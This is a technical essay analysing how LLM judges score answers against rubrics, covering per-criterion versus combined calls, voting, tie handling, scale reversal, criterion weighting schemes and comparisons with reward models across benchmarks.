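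A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or check the whole rubric in one call, which is cheaper. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with one call, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. Both judges gave reasons before each verdict, and they scored 7 to 9 points lower when they didn't.

The way Pan and colleagues chose and labeled their cases exaggerates the advantage of judging each criterion in a separate call. They included a criterion only if judges disagreed about it when given the whole list, and the Easy labels are the same judges' verdicts when given one criterion at a time.

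RuVerBench is a fairer test because its labels come from people. Peng and colleagues had judges assess several criteria per call on a fifth of the cases. For research reports, the effect on six judges' accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. For coding sessions, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 15 points. The coding sample has only about 170 cases, so the exact losses are uncertain, but they are large and consistent. Judges evidently miss some of the evidence when they have to search a 50,000-token record for five criteria at once.

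Another way to use more computation is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right with probability $p$ on a particular criterion, the majority of $k$ independent votes, with $k$ odd, is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a judge has probability $p = 0.8$ of giving the correct verdict on a criterion, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.90. If $p = 0.3$, the probability falls to 0.22. Voting therefore helps only on criteria where the judge is right more often than not. On the coding sessions, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points, while nine votes lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.6. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than not on about a fifth of the criteria, and on those, more votes made the wrong verdict more likely.

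A second judge could correct a judge's systematic errors if it tended to make different ones. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, which Peng and colleagues consider surprisingly low. If overlap means the number of cases two judges both get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, because judges this accurate would rarely be wrong on the same case. The judges therefore share far more errors than chance would produce, although each also makes many that the others don't.

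Rao and Callison-Burch found an even stronger pattern on criteria with graded levels. They compared LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. Combining the verdicts of several judges never clearly beat using the best single judge.

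### Strict and lenient judges

Judges also differ in how much evidence they require before marking a criterion as met. Pan and colleagues had three judges check the same set of answers from a small Qwen model. When the judges checked the whole list of criteria in one call and gave no reasons, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the criteria as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. When they checked each criterion in a separate call and gave reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%.

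A model's strictness can vary with the task. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient on research reports, where it accepted near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap between judges and people in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans for machine-learning projects. For each of 100 research goals, three experts and three LLM judges checked plans from the trained model and the original model against a rubric of ten criteria. The table gives the share of criteria on which each judge agreed with the majority of the experts. Each range covers the two sets of plans.

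| Judge | Experts said "not met" | Experts said "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96–98% | 31–34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89–91% | 46–49% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 95–98% | 22–29% |

A judge that rejected everything would score 100% in the first column, so the high figures there don't show that a judge is accurate. For the trained model's plans, the published figures imply that the experts considered about 84% of the criteria met, so about 78% of the criteria Claude rejected were ones the experts had accepted. When Claude judged a criterion met, the experts agreed about 98% of the time. Kappa for the three judges was only 0.10 to 0.25.

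The experts usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges had a stricter standard. They had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as whether it was specific, well justified and cost-efficient, and a single violation meant that the criterion wasn't met. If a part of a plan that satisfied the experts had an 85% chance of passing each guideline, and the chances were independent, it would pass all seven only $0.85^7 \approx 32\%$ of the time, which is close to Claude's figures. I think the scoring rule explains more of the gap than any general harshness in the models.

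Low agreement with experts on criteria doesn't necessarily mean low agreement on preferences. GPT-5-Thinking had the lowest kappa on the criteria, but when it directly chose the better of two plans, it agreed with the experts 75% of the time, more than either of the other judges.

On graded scales, strict judges give low scores. Rao and Callison-Burch's tests include ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners that people rated from 1 to 5. The human labels were 4 or 5 in 36% of cases. None of the three LLM judges gave a 4 or 5 more than about 4% of the time, and they matched the exact label only 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for a human rater. The judges' scores were also too low on average on five of the other six sets with graded criteria.

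Part of the gap on ELLIPSE comes from rounding. Nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which raised the labels by almost a quarter of a level on average. The raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the text the judges received, such as how good an essay must be to earn a 5. But the text can't explain the whole gap, because Perplexity's Decider, another model that returns only probabilities, was given the same descriptions and matched 51% of the labels in its best configuration.

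If a judge consistently scores too low, adding a constant to its scores should help. Judges fell furthest below human accuracy on the criteria they scored most harshly, and this pattern disappeared when Rao and Callison-Burch shifted the scores on each criterion to correct for the average error. But a shift can't fix mistakes about which essay is better, and estimating the shift requires human ratings.

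A preference between two answers often needs no such correction. If a judge scores both answers one point too low, the same answer still wins, unless both end up at the bottom of the scale. Yes/no verdicts are more sensitive to how strict the judge is. A strict judge gives the same "no" to an answer that nearly meets a criterion and one that ignores it. A lenient judge gives the same "yes" to an answer that fully meets the criterion and one that nearly does.

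A judge's strictness would distort results most if it depended on who wrote the answer. LLM judges sometimes favor their own answers, which is called self-preference, and an ambiguous criterion makes this easier. In the study of research plans, GPT-5-Thinking received the highest scores and was also one of the three judges. Goel and colleagues therefore recalculated the results without its verdicts, and it still scored highest. This rules out self-preference as the explanation for its lead but doesn't measure the size of the bias.

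### The numbering of the scale

On a graded scale, the numbers are only labels for descriptions such as "excellent" or "poor". Reversing them, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means poor, shouldn't change the judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction with

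$$\tilde s^r = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^r$$

so that a 2 on a reversed five-point scale becomes a 4.

Judges don't always repeat their own scores even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. The effect of the numbering is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the agreement between the two normal runs and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the agreement between a normal run and the converted reversed run. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same $A_{\text{flip}}$, at 81% and 82%. But Gemma repeated 98% of its own scores under the normal scale and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so reversing the numbers cost Gemma 17 points and GPT-5.4 just 4.

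The effect was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the confidence interval excluded zero in most of them. It reached 25 points for GPT-4o-mini on the summaries. Larger models weren't reliably less affected. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more affected than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

The numbering mattered most for qualities such as coherence and relevance, and least for a summary's consistency with its source. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check a criterion against something outside the answer. They note exceptions, such as safety, which has fairly explicit criteria but was strongly affected.

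Averaging the scores from both directions improved accuracy in 17 of 21 tests on preference pairs. On JudgeBench, the four open-weight judges gained between 1.5 and 2.9 points. Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, because an average of two scores can fall between whole numbers. The method also takes twice as much compute.

Kim and colleagues didn't test yes/no verdicts, which have no numbers to reverse. One could test these similarly by reversing the question, asking whether an answer contains jargon instead of whether it avoids jargon, and checking whether the judge's verdicts also reverse.

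### When wrong verdicts still give the right choice

With specific criteria, agreement with people can be much higher than in most of these results. It was 97.5% on 2,830 pairs in Personalized RewardBench, which tests judgments about individual users' preferences. But choosing between two answers is easier than judging every criterion correctly, especially when only one answer meets the criteria.

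Suppose a rubric has three criteria, and response A meets all of them while response B meets none. A judge that gets each verdict right 85% of the time, independently, scores A higher in 95% of cases and ties the two in another 4%. With ties split evenly, it chooses correctly 97% of the time. If the responses differ on only one criterion, the same judge chooses correctly at most 85% of the time, because errors on the other two criteria can only make the choice less reliable. Many of RubricBench's pairs are probably closer to this second case, since the researchers selected them to be hard to tell apart.

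## Turning verdicts on criteria into a preference

After checking the criteria, a judge has to combine the verdicts and name a winner. Two answers often get the same score on yes/no criteria, and papers handle these ties differently.

Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy on the pairs it decides and $t$ its tie rate. Its overall accuracy is

$$a(1-t) \ \text{ if ties count as errors,} \qquad a(1-t)+\frac{t}{2} \ \text{ if each tie earns half credit.}$$

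If a judge ties on 30% of pairs ($t = 0.30$) and agrees with the human preference on 70% of the rest ($a = 0.70$), its agreement is 49% when ties count as errors, 64% when they get half credit, and 70% when they are left out. Half credit is the score the judge would get on average by tossing a coin whenever it tied.

*AD4EDU* (2026) uses a rubric judge to compare pairs of audio descriptions of university lectures, written for blind and low-vision learners. One description in each pair has a deliberate defect. The judge picks a description in 72% of the pairs, and 88.3% of those picks are correct.

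| Treatment of ties | 70% right, 30% tied | Lecture descriptions | Papers that do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 49% | 64% | *GenRubric*, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* |
| Give half credit | 64% | 78% | *Rubrics on Trial*, *Not All Criteria Matter* |
| Leave out | 70% | 88% | Tkachenko and colleagues |

Leaving ties out also means that each rubric is scored on a different set of pairs. Tkachenko and colleagues drop near-ties as well, where the scores differ by 0.10 or less. Of 3,441 comparisons on RubricBench, this leaves 1,760 for their own method, Rubricon, and 1,938 for RRD, Shen and colleagues' method, which splits and filters criteria. Rubricon's 59.8% agreement with the labels covers about half of the comparisons. If each dropped comparison earned half credit, Rubricon would score 55.0% and RRD 54.9%.

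### Scores below 50%

A judge can score below 50% without preferring the worse answer. The lowest PPE score that Fu and colleagues report is about 31%. If ties count as errors, a judge that ties on 48% of pairs and is right on 60% of the rest would score 31%. If the test also includes votes where the user called a tie, and these make up a third of the votes and give the judge no credit, the judge would only have to tie on about 23% of the others to get the same score. In both cases, half credit for every tie would raise the score from 31% to 55%.

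Ties could also explain GPT-4o's 42.9% on JudgeBench with prompt-only rubrics, since Shen and colleagues name a winner only when one response scores strictly higher than the other.

Unreadable output can also push a score below chance. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 4-billion-parameter Rubric-RM judge gave a readable verdict on only 62.7% of the pairs in one test. It was right on 51.3% of those, but counting the rest as errors lowered its score to 32.2%. The 8-billion-parameter version was right on 57.5% of its readable verdicts but scored only 22.8%, because it produced fewer of them.

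Ties can't explain the low scores on RubricBench, because Zhang and colleagues made every judge answer A or B.

### Breaking ties

Judges can often tell two answers apart even when they give both the same score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores about 67% of the time. When it compared answers directly, it called a tie on only 3.9% of pairs. On 3,662 pairs with tied scores where the reference labels favored one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. This suggests that a rubric judge could score answers separately, then compare them directly if they tie.

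Direct comparison may help even when there is no tie. *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tests judgments of web development work, found that comparing two results consistently beat grading each separately. A rubric was clearly better than a simple rating scale for separate grading, but the rubric and the scale did about equally well for direct comparison.

In *AD4EDU*, the judge breaks ties with the rubric's subscores. This raises the share of decided pairs from 72% to 88% and slightly raises accuracy on decided pairs, to 89.1%, so the judge must be right on more than 90% of the newly decided pairs. Further tie-breaks raise the share decided to 99% but lower accuracy to 85.4%, so the judge is right on only about 56% of the pairs they add.

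Another option is to make some criteria graded and keep them separate from the strict ones. ReVeR, the judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, divides a rubric into hard rules, scored 0 or 1, and principles, scored from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules the answer meets and $\bar p$ is its average score on the principles. The principles add up to less than 1 point, so they only matter when both answers meet the same number of hard rules. In one example, a user wants advice on choosing a college and says that the letter "p" must appear at least 15 times. ReVeR counts the letters with a program, finds 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and scores them 3.10 and 2.00. This stops an answer from making up for a broken rule with charm. It also raises the cost of putting a criterion in the wrong category. If "exactly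 three points" were the only hard rule in the blockchain example, the answer full of jargon would win no matter how unreadable the grandparents found it.

Reducing ties doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Through reinforcement learning that gave no reward for a tie, ReVeR's rubric writer learned to write more principles. On RubricBench's chat pairs, the tie rate fell from 3.5% to 0.9%, but accuracy also slipped from 52.7% to 52.3%. Because ties count as errors, deciding the extra pairs by coin toss would have raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average. The new rubrics were therefore slightly less accurate on the pairs they decided. The paper also reports that decisions based on principles are less reliable than those based on hard rules.

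Sometimes a tie is the right verdict. In the human preference data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzes, the median tie rate is 11.4%, rising to 21.1% when neither side wins clearly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) allows for ties by setting the minimum score difference needed for a preference so that the judge ties about as often as people do. PPE's accuracy measure leaves out users' ties, so a judge gets no credit for correctly calling a tie.

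### What good weights do

Ties are common when every criterion has the same weight. Unequal weights break many of these ties and determine how much each criterion counts when the verdicts conflict. Shen and colleagues show what the weights should achieve by deriving a bound on the probability of a wrong choice.

Let $Y$ be 1 if answer A is better and −1 if B is. Criterion $k$ gives a verdict of 1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. Its edge $\mu_k$ is the share of pairs on which it favors the better answer minus the share on which it favors the worse one. For example, a criterion that favors the better answer on 35% of pairs and the worse one on 15% has an edge of 0.2. For a given $Y$, the average verdict is $\mu_k Y$, and any departure from it is noise. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives how much each criterion's noise varies and how strongly the noise of different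 criteria moves together.

1. With weights $w$, the better answer leads by $w^\top\mu$ on average. Call this lead $m$. The noise $N$ around it has variance $V = w^\top\Sigma w$.
2. The judge fails to choose the better answer only if the noise wipes out the lead, so that $N \le -m$.
3. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$P(N \le -m) \le e^{-\lambda m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda N}\big] \le e^{-\lambda m + \lambda^2 V/2}$$

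4. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = m/V$, which gives

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

The bound gets tighter as the fraction grows, so good weights make the lead large compared with the noise. But the bound is too loose to predict accuracy. For 20 independent criteria that are each right 60% of the time, it only guarantees an error rate below about 66%, while a majority vote would be wrong about 19% of the time.

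Suppose a rubric has three criteria, each with edge $\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in the first two has a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they measure nearly the same thing, and the noise in the third is independent. The last column of the table gives the fraction in units of $\mu^2/\sigma^2$.

| Weighting | First | Second | Third | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.88 |
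| Whitened | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Best possible | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 2.05 |
| Second criterion deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, the lead is $3\mu$ and the noise variance is $(3 + 2 \times 0.9)\sigma^2$, so the squared lead divided by the variance is 9/4.8, or 1.88, in units of $\mu^2/\sigma^2$. Three independent criteria would give 3. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but calculating them requires the edges, which are unknown without preference labels. Whitened weights, proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, need only the covariance. Whitening converts the verdicts into uncorrelated ones with equal variance and weights those equally. In this example it does no better than deleting one of the two similar criteria, so it should add little once a good filter has removed duplicates.

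Correlation between criteria also limits how much a longer rubric helps. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.2 and all have equal weights, seven criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to 4.2, and a rubric of any length is equivalent to fewer than five.

Whitening can do worse than equal weights when the similar criteria are also the important ones. If the first two criteria have twice the edge of the third, equal weights give 5.21, which is almost the best possible, and whitened weights give 5.08. The covariance may also be hard to estimate, because RRD generates new criteria for every prompt. If it were estimated from only the eight sample answers, with about 20 criteria, the covariance matrix would have no inverse without some adjustment.

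### RRD's three weightings

Shen and colleagues compared equal weights, weights that a language model assigned, and whitened weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Weighting | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE votes | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Assigned by the model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

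For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, whitening beats equal weights by 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs. That gain is more than noise only if whitening changed the winner on fewer than about 36 pairs. Whitening beats the model's weights by 0.9 points, or about three pairs, which could be luck however few winners changed. PPE has enough votes to distinguish smaller gains from noise. On PPE, whitening's 2.5-point gain over equal weights is well beyond noise, and its 1.1-point lead over the model's weights is probably beyond noise too, unless nearly a third of the winners changed.

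The researchers also varied when the search for criteria stopped, ending it after 5, 10, 15 or 20 rejected proposals. Averaged over these settings, GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy was 68.1% with equal weights, 69.6% with the model's weights and 72.5% with whitened weights. Whitening helped most in the longest search, where it was 6.8 percentage points better than equal weights. The theory predicts this if longer searches add more overlapping criteria.

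But whitening also breaks ties, and this could explain much of the gain. Equal weights produce only whole-number totals, while whitened weights are fractions that rarely add up to the same total. If equal weights tied on 7% of the JudgeBench pairs and those ties counted as errors, settling them by coin toss would add 3.5 points. Giving half credit for ties would remove this advantage.

### Asking which criterion matters more

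*Not All Criteria Matter* includes such a test, comparing several weightings on the same rubrics and verdicts, with half credit for ties. Whitening gains 1.0 point over equal weights on JudgeBench and 0.9 on RubricBench. The rubrics differ from RRD's, and their criteria may overlap less, but the small gains suggest that tie-breaking contributed to RRD's results.

Whitening treats a correct answer and a friendly closing as equally important if their noise has the same variance and isn't correlated. The paper's own method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), tries to measure importance directly. It shows a language model the prompt and the rubric, and asks which of two criteria matters more. ICW asks about every pair in both orders and ignores a preference that changes with the order. For criteria $i$ and $j$, it then records

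$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \text{ matters more} \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if } j \text{ matters more} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed ratio above 1. If the comparisons agree perfectly, there are weights with $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$ for every pair. They rarely do, so ICW uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives a compromise. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, for example by ranking three criteria in a circle, the model sees its earlier reasons and compares them all again.

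In one of the paper's examples, the question is about the capital of France. One answer correctly names Paris, and the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins by two criteria to one. If the model rates correctness as more important than the other two criteria and rates those two equally, the weights are in the ratio $\alpha : 1 : 1$. With $\alpha = 2$ the answers tie, and with $\alpha = 3$ the correct one wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

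The table gives accuracy in percent. For "direct" weights, the model assigned numbers to all the criteria at once.

| Test set | Equal | Direct | Whitened | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
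| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

ICW scores highest on every set, though often only slightly above whitening. The paper's headline gain of 5.79% is relative to the equal-weight score on the precise-instruction set, where the difference is 4.2 points. On RubricBench, ICW's 2.4-point gain over equal weights is larger than noise would explain if the two methods picked different winners on fewer than about 190 of the 1,147 pairs. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates ICW's scores a little.

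When the model compared all the pairs of criteria in one call instead of one pair at a time, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, just below the accuracy with equal weights. Separate comparisons take many calls, 20 for a rubric with five criteria and 380 for one with 20, but ICW can reuse the weights for any number of answers to the same prompt.

Better verdicts may help more than better weights. On RM-Bench's chat pairs with equal weights, accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 74.0% depending on which of five models checked the criteria. ICW added 0.3 to 2.9 points for the same models. Weights matter much more when most criteria are nearly useless, as in Sun and colleagues' Support Vector Rubrics, where equal weighting scored 18.5 points lower.

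### Separate checks or one overall verdict

A judge can avoid weights by considering the criteria together and giving one verdict. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this holistic approach with atomic ones, which split the text into claims. The judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Every design used a single call, with the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions.

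On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several answers, half the candidates were copies of the reference and the other half left out part of it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What the judge splits into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| The reference answer | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 |
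| Both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 75.5 |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims does worst because the resulting list can't include what the answer omits. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 87% when it split the reference. The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the basic atomic one didn't, but in a smaller test, adding completeness to the atomic prompt didn't close the gap between the two.

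On TruthfulQA, however, checking each claim in the candidate answer was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for every judge, and 3.3 points more accurate for Gemini Flash Lite. The bad answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, and a false claim is easier to find in a list of claims than a missing one.

The best design also depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as supported. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine incomplete ones as supported. One gave the correct date when the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified but omitted its passage through Congress, which the reference also covered. With these labels, splitting the reference went from first place to last for all three judges, although the designs differed by only a few answers.

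None of these labels records a preference between two answers, so the study can't show whether a rubric judge should add up its verdicts or choose freely. It does support writing down what a good answer should contain before checking an answer. A prompt-specific rubric does this without a reference answer, provided whoever writes the rubric knows what to ask for.

Results on RubricBench suggest that letting the judge choose the winner freely can work well. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right answer on 83.1% of pairs when it applied the human rubrics and had to name a winner. The best weighted sum in *Not All Criteria Matter* reached 79.5% with the same rubrics. However, a different model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, checked the criteria for that sum, so the gap could come from the models instead of the method. Running both methods with the same model would be a simple way to settle this.

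### Combining comparisons with a rubric

Direct comparisons separate close answers well, but they don't show whether the winner is any good. A rubric can show this, but it leaves many answers tied. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to rank the items for each prompt and a rubric to put those rankings on one scale. It tests this on documents retrieved by a search system, not on chatbot answers.

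A language model scores documents in groups of ten. The method keeps only the differences between these scores and fits a ranking score $\theta_i$ to each document, so that a larger gap between two documents means a stronger preference. The ranking scores aren't comparable between searches, because the best of 150 poor documents can get as high a score as the best of 150 excellent ones.

The model then checks each document against five yes/no criteria, from "is it on the right topic?" to "does it treat the topic in depth?" For search $j$, the method models the probability of passing criterion $c$ as

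$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The difficulty $\beta_c$ and the sharpness $\gamma_c$ of a criterion are the same for every search. The numbers $\tau_j$ and $\alpha_j$ stretch and shift the ranking scores of one search to fit its documents' results on the criteria. If hardly any document in a search is even on topic, for example, the whole ranking moves down.

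Forty-six people graded documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. But the stretch $\tau_j$ is always positive, so calibration never changes the order of documents within a search. It would not change accuracy on a preference benchmark, where both answers belong to the same prompt.

The ranking still helps within a search. Schmidt and colleagues compared its top ten documents with the top ten from the rubric alone. The rubric counts the criteria each document passes, which leaves many documents tied. Three other language models chose the list that used comparisons in at least 80% of the searches where they chose one list over the other. People didn't judge these lists, so the result shows agreement among models.

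The method also agreed with people more often when the score difference was larger. In the human study, people graded the documents from two systems' top-five lists one at a time, without knowing which list each came from. The researchers then used the grades to work out which list each person favored. The majority's choice matched the method's 96.8% of the time when the lists' scores differed by at least 0.20, but only 47.2% of the time when they differed by less than 0.02. A rubric judge could use a similar threshold to call a tie when the difference is too small to predict what people prefer. For chatbot answers, a common scale would be most useful when neither answer is acceptable, as with the two MongoDB converters that don't work, because calibrated scores could show that both are poor even though a judge comparing them has to pick one.

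## Rubric judges against plain judges and reward models, skill by skill

A rubric can make a judge much better at one skill and much worse at another without changing its average accuracy. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B as a plain judge, with rubrics it wrote from the prompt, and with SVR, their method of learning criteria from preference data. They compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that uses no rubric. The table gives accuracy in percent.

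| Test set | No rubric | Self-generated | SVR | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 96.1 | 80.7 | 95.5 | 99.4 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 88.8 | 72.9 | 87.3 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 98.3 | 87.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 91.4 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 95.7 |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 76.6 | 73.2 | 80.6 | 84.5 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 67.5 | 70.2 | 81.9 | 64.1 |
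| RewardBench 2, math | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 77.6 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 83.3 | 84.4 | 72.4 | 96.7 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 93.9 | 79.2 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 91.1 | 72.5 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 81.8 | 68.1 | 83.9 | 84.9 |
| **Average** | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 90.3 |

On RewardBench 2, a judge probably gets an item right only if it prefers the good answer to all three bad ones. Sun and colleagues call their measure pairwise accuracy, but one judge they tested scored 29.5% on precise instructions, far below the 50% that guessing would get on single pairs.

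SVR averages only 0.2 points above the plain judge, but it scores 14 points higher on precise instructions and 11 points lower on RewardBench 2's safety prompts. Self-generated rubrics lose 8.5 points on average, mostly on RewardBench and RM-Bench. GPT-4o also lost accuracy with prompt-only rubrics in Shen and colleagues' tests.

### Instruction following

SVR's gain on precise instructions is 23 of the 160 prompts, too many to be chance regardless of how many verdicts changed. Self-generated rubrics gained only 2.7 points, which counts against the proposed explanation that explicit constraints are easy to check. If that were the reason, self-generated rubrics should help almost as much, since the model only has to copy the constraint from the prompt.

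A better explanation is the priority a judge gives the constraint. The four answers to each prompt are of similar quality, so the correct choice usually depends on the constraint. A self-generated rubric has four to seven criteria, and the answer that obeys the constraint can still lose on the others. SVR usually gives most of the weight to a single criterion, and one of the most heavily weighted criteria in its bank is that the response "directly fulfills the user's explicit instruction". A plain judge might gain as much from one sentence telling it to put explicit constraints first, but Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

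Some constraints also require counting, which language models do poorly just by reading the text. ReVeR, the 4-billion-parameter judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026), can run a program to count instead. The paper compares it with several other judges, again in percent.

| Judge | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs | RewardBench 2, precise | RewardBench 2, focus | JudgeBench, knowledge | JudgeBench, reasoning |
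|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeR, 4B | 83.3 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 69.6 | 64.4 | 72.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B, same procedure | 70.7 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 53.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8B | 70.8 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 89.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| TIR-Judge, 8B | 83.0 | 68.4 | – | – | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| RRM, 32B | 60.2 | 60.8 | 34.4 | 83.6 | 69.5 | 79.9 |

ReVeR leads on IFEval and IFBench, which consist of instructions that a program can check, and on precise instructions. TIR-Judge also runs programs but doesn't give a separate verdict on each criterion. On the IFEval pairs it matches ReVeR and beats Rubric-ARM, which only reads the answers, by 12 points, so running code seems to explain most of ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM there. On the IFBench pairs ReVeR beats TIR-Judge by 7.5 points, so ReVeR's rubrics or training must also help. The training clearly matters, since the untrained model had the same program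 tool and scored only 27.7% on precise instructions.

The prompt that demands at least 15 uses of the letter "p" isolates the effect of how a criterion is checked, because ReVeR and Rubric-ARM wrote nearly the same rule for it. ReVeR counted with a program and chose the correct answer in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM judged by reading and chose the wrong answer in all three repeats of both presentation orders.

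These scores can't be compared with those of GPT-OSS-120B because the two papers report different results for the same judge. Rubric-ARM scores 41.9% on precise instructions here and 53.1% in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### Chat

Self-generated rubrics cost GPT-OSS-120B 15 points on RewardBench's chat pairs but gained it 10 on RubricBench's, where it rose from 44.6% to 54.7%. Much of this contrast comes from where the judge started. Suppose a rubric reverses a fraction $f$ of the verdicts, regardless of whether they were right. A judge with accuracy $a$ then scores

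$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)f = a - f(2a-1)$$

Randomly reversing a fraction $f = 0.167$ of verdicts lowers accuracy from 96.1% to 80.7%, matching the drop on RewardBench. Reversing the same fraction would raise a judge's accuracy from 44.6% to 46.4%, because a judge that is wrong more often than right benefits from random reversals. The actual RubricBench score was 8 points higher than 46.4%, so the rubrics there did provide some useful information.

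The losses on hard chat and RM-Bench are as large as if 17% to 23% of the verdicts had been reversed at random. One likely cause is the instruction to use only the rubric's criteria. A judge that follows it has to ignore any flaw the criteria don't cover, even though a plain judge could count that flaw against the answer.

### Focus, and a compressed judge

Self-generated rubrics lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on Focus from 89.3% to 80.4%, a loss of about 44 prompts, even though Focus ought to be easy for a rubric judge because the bad answers respond to a different question. For the question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb, a rubric might list historical context, several perspectives and a clear structure as criteria, and an essay on postwar diplomacy could meet all three without answering the question.

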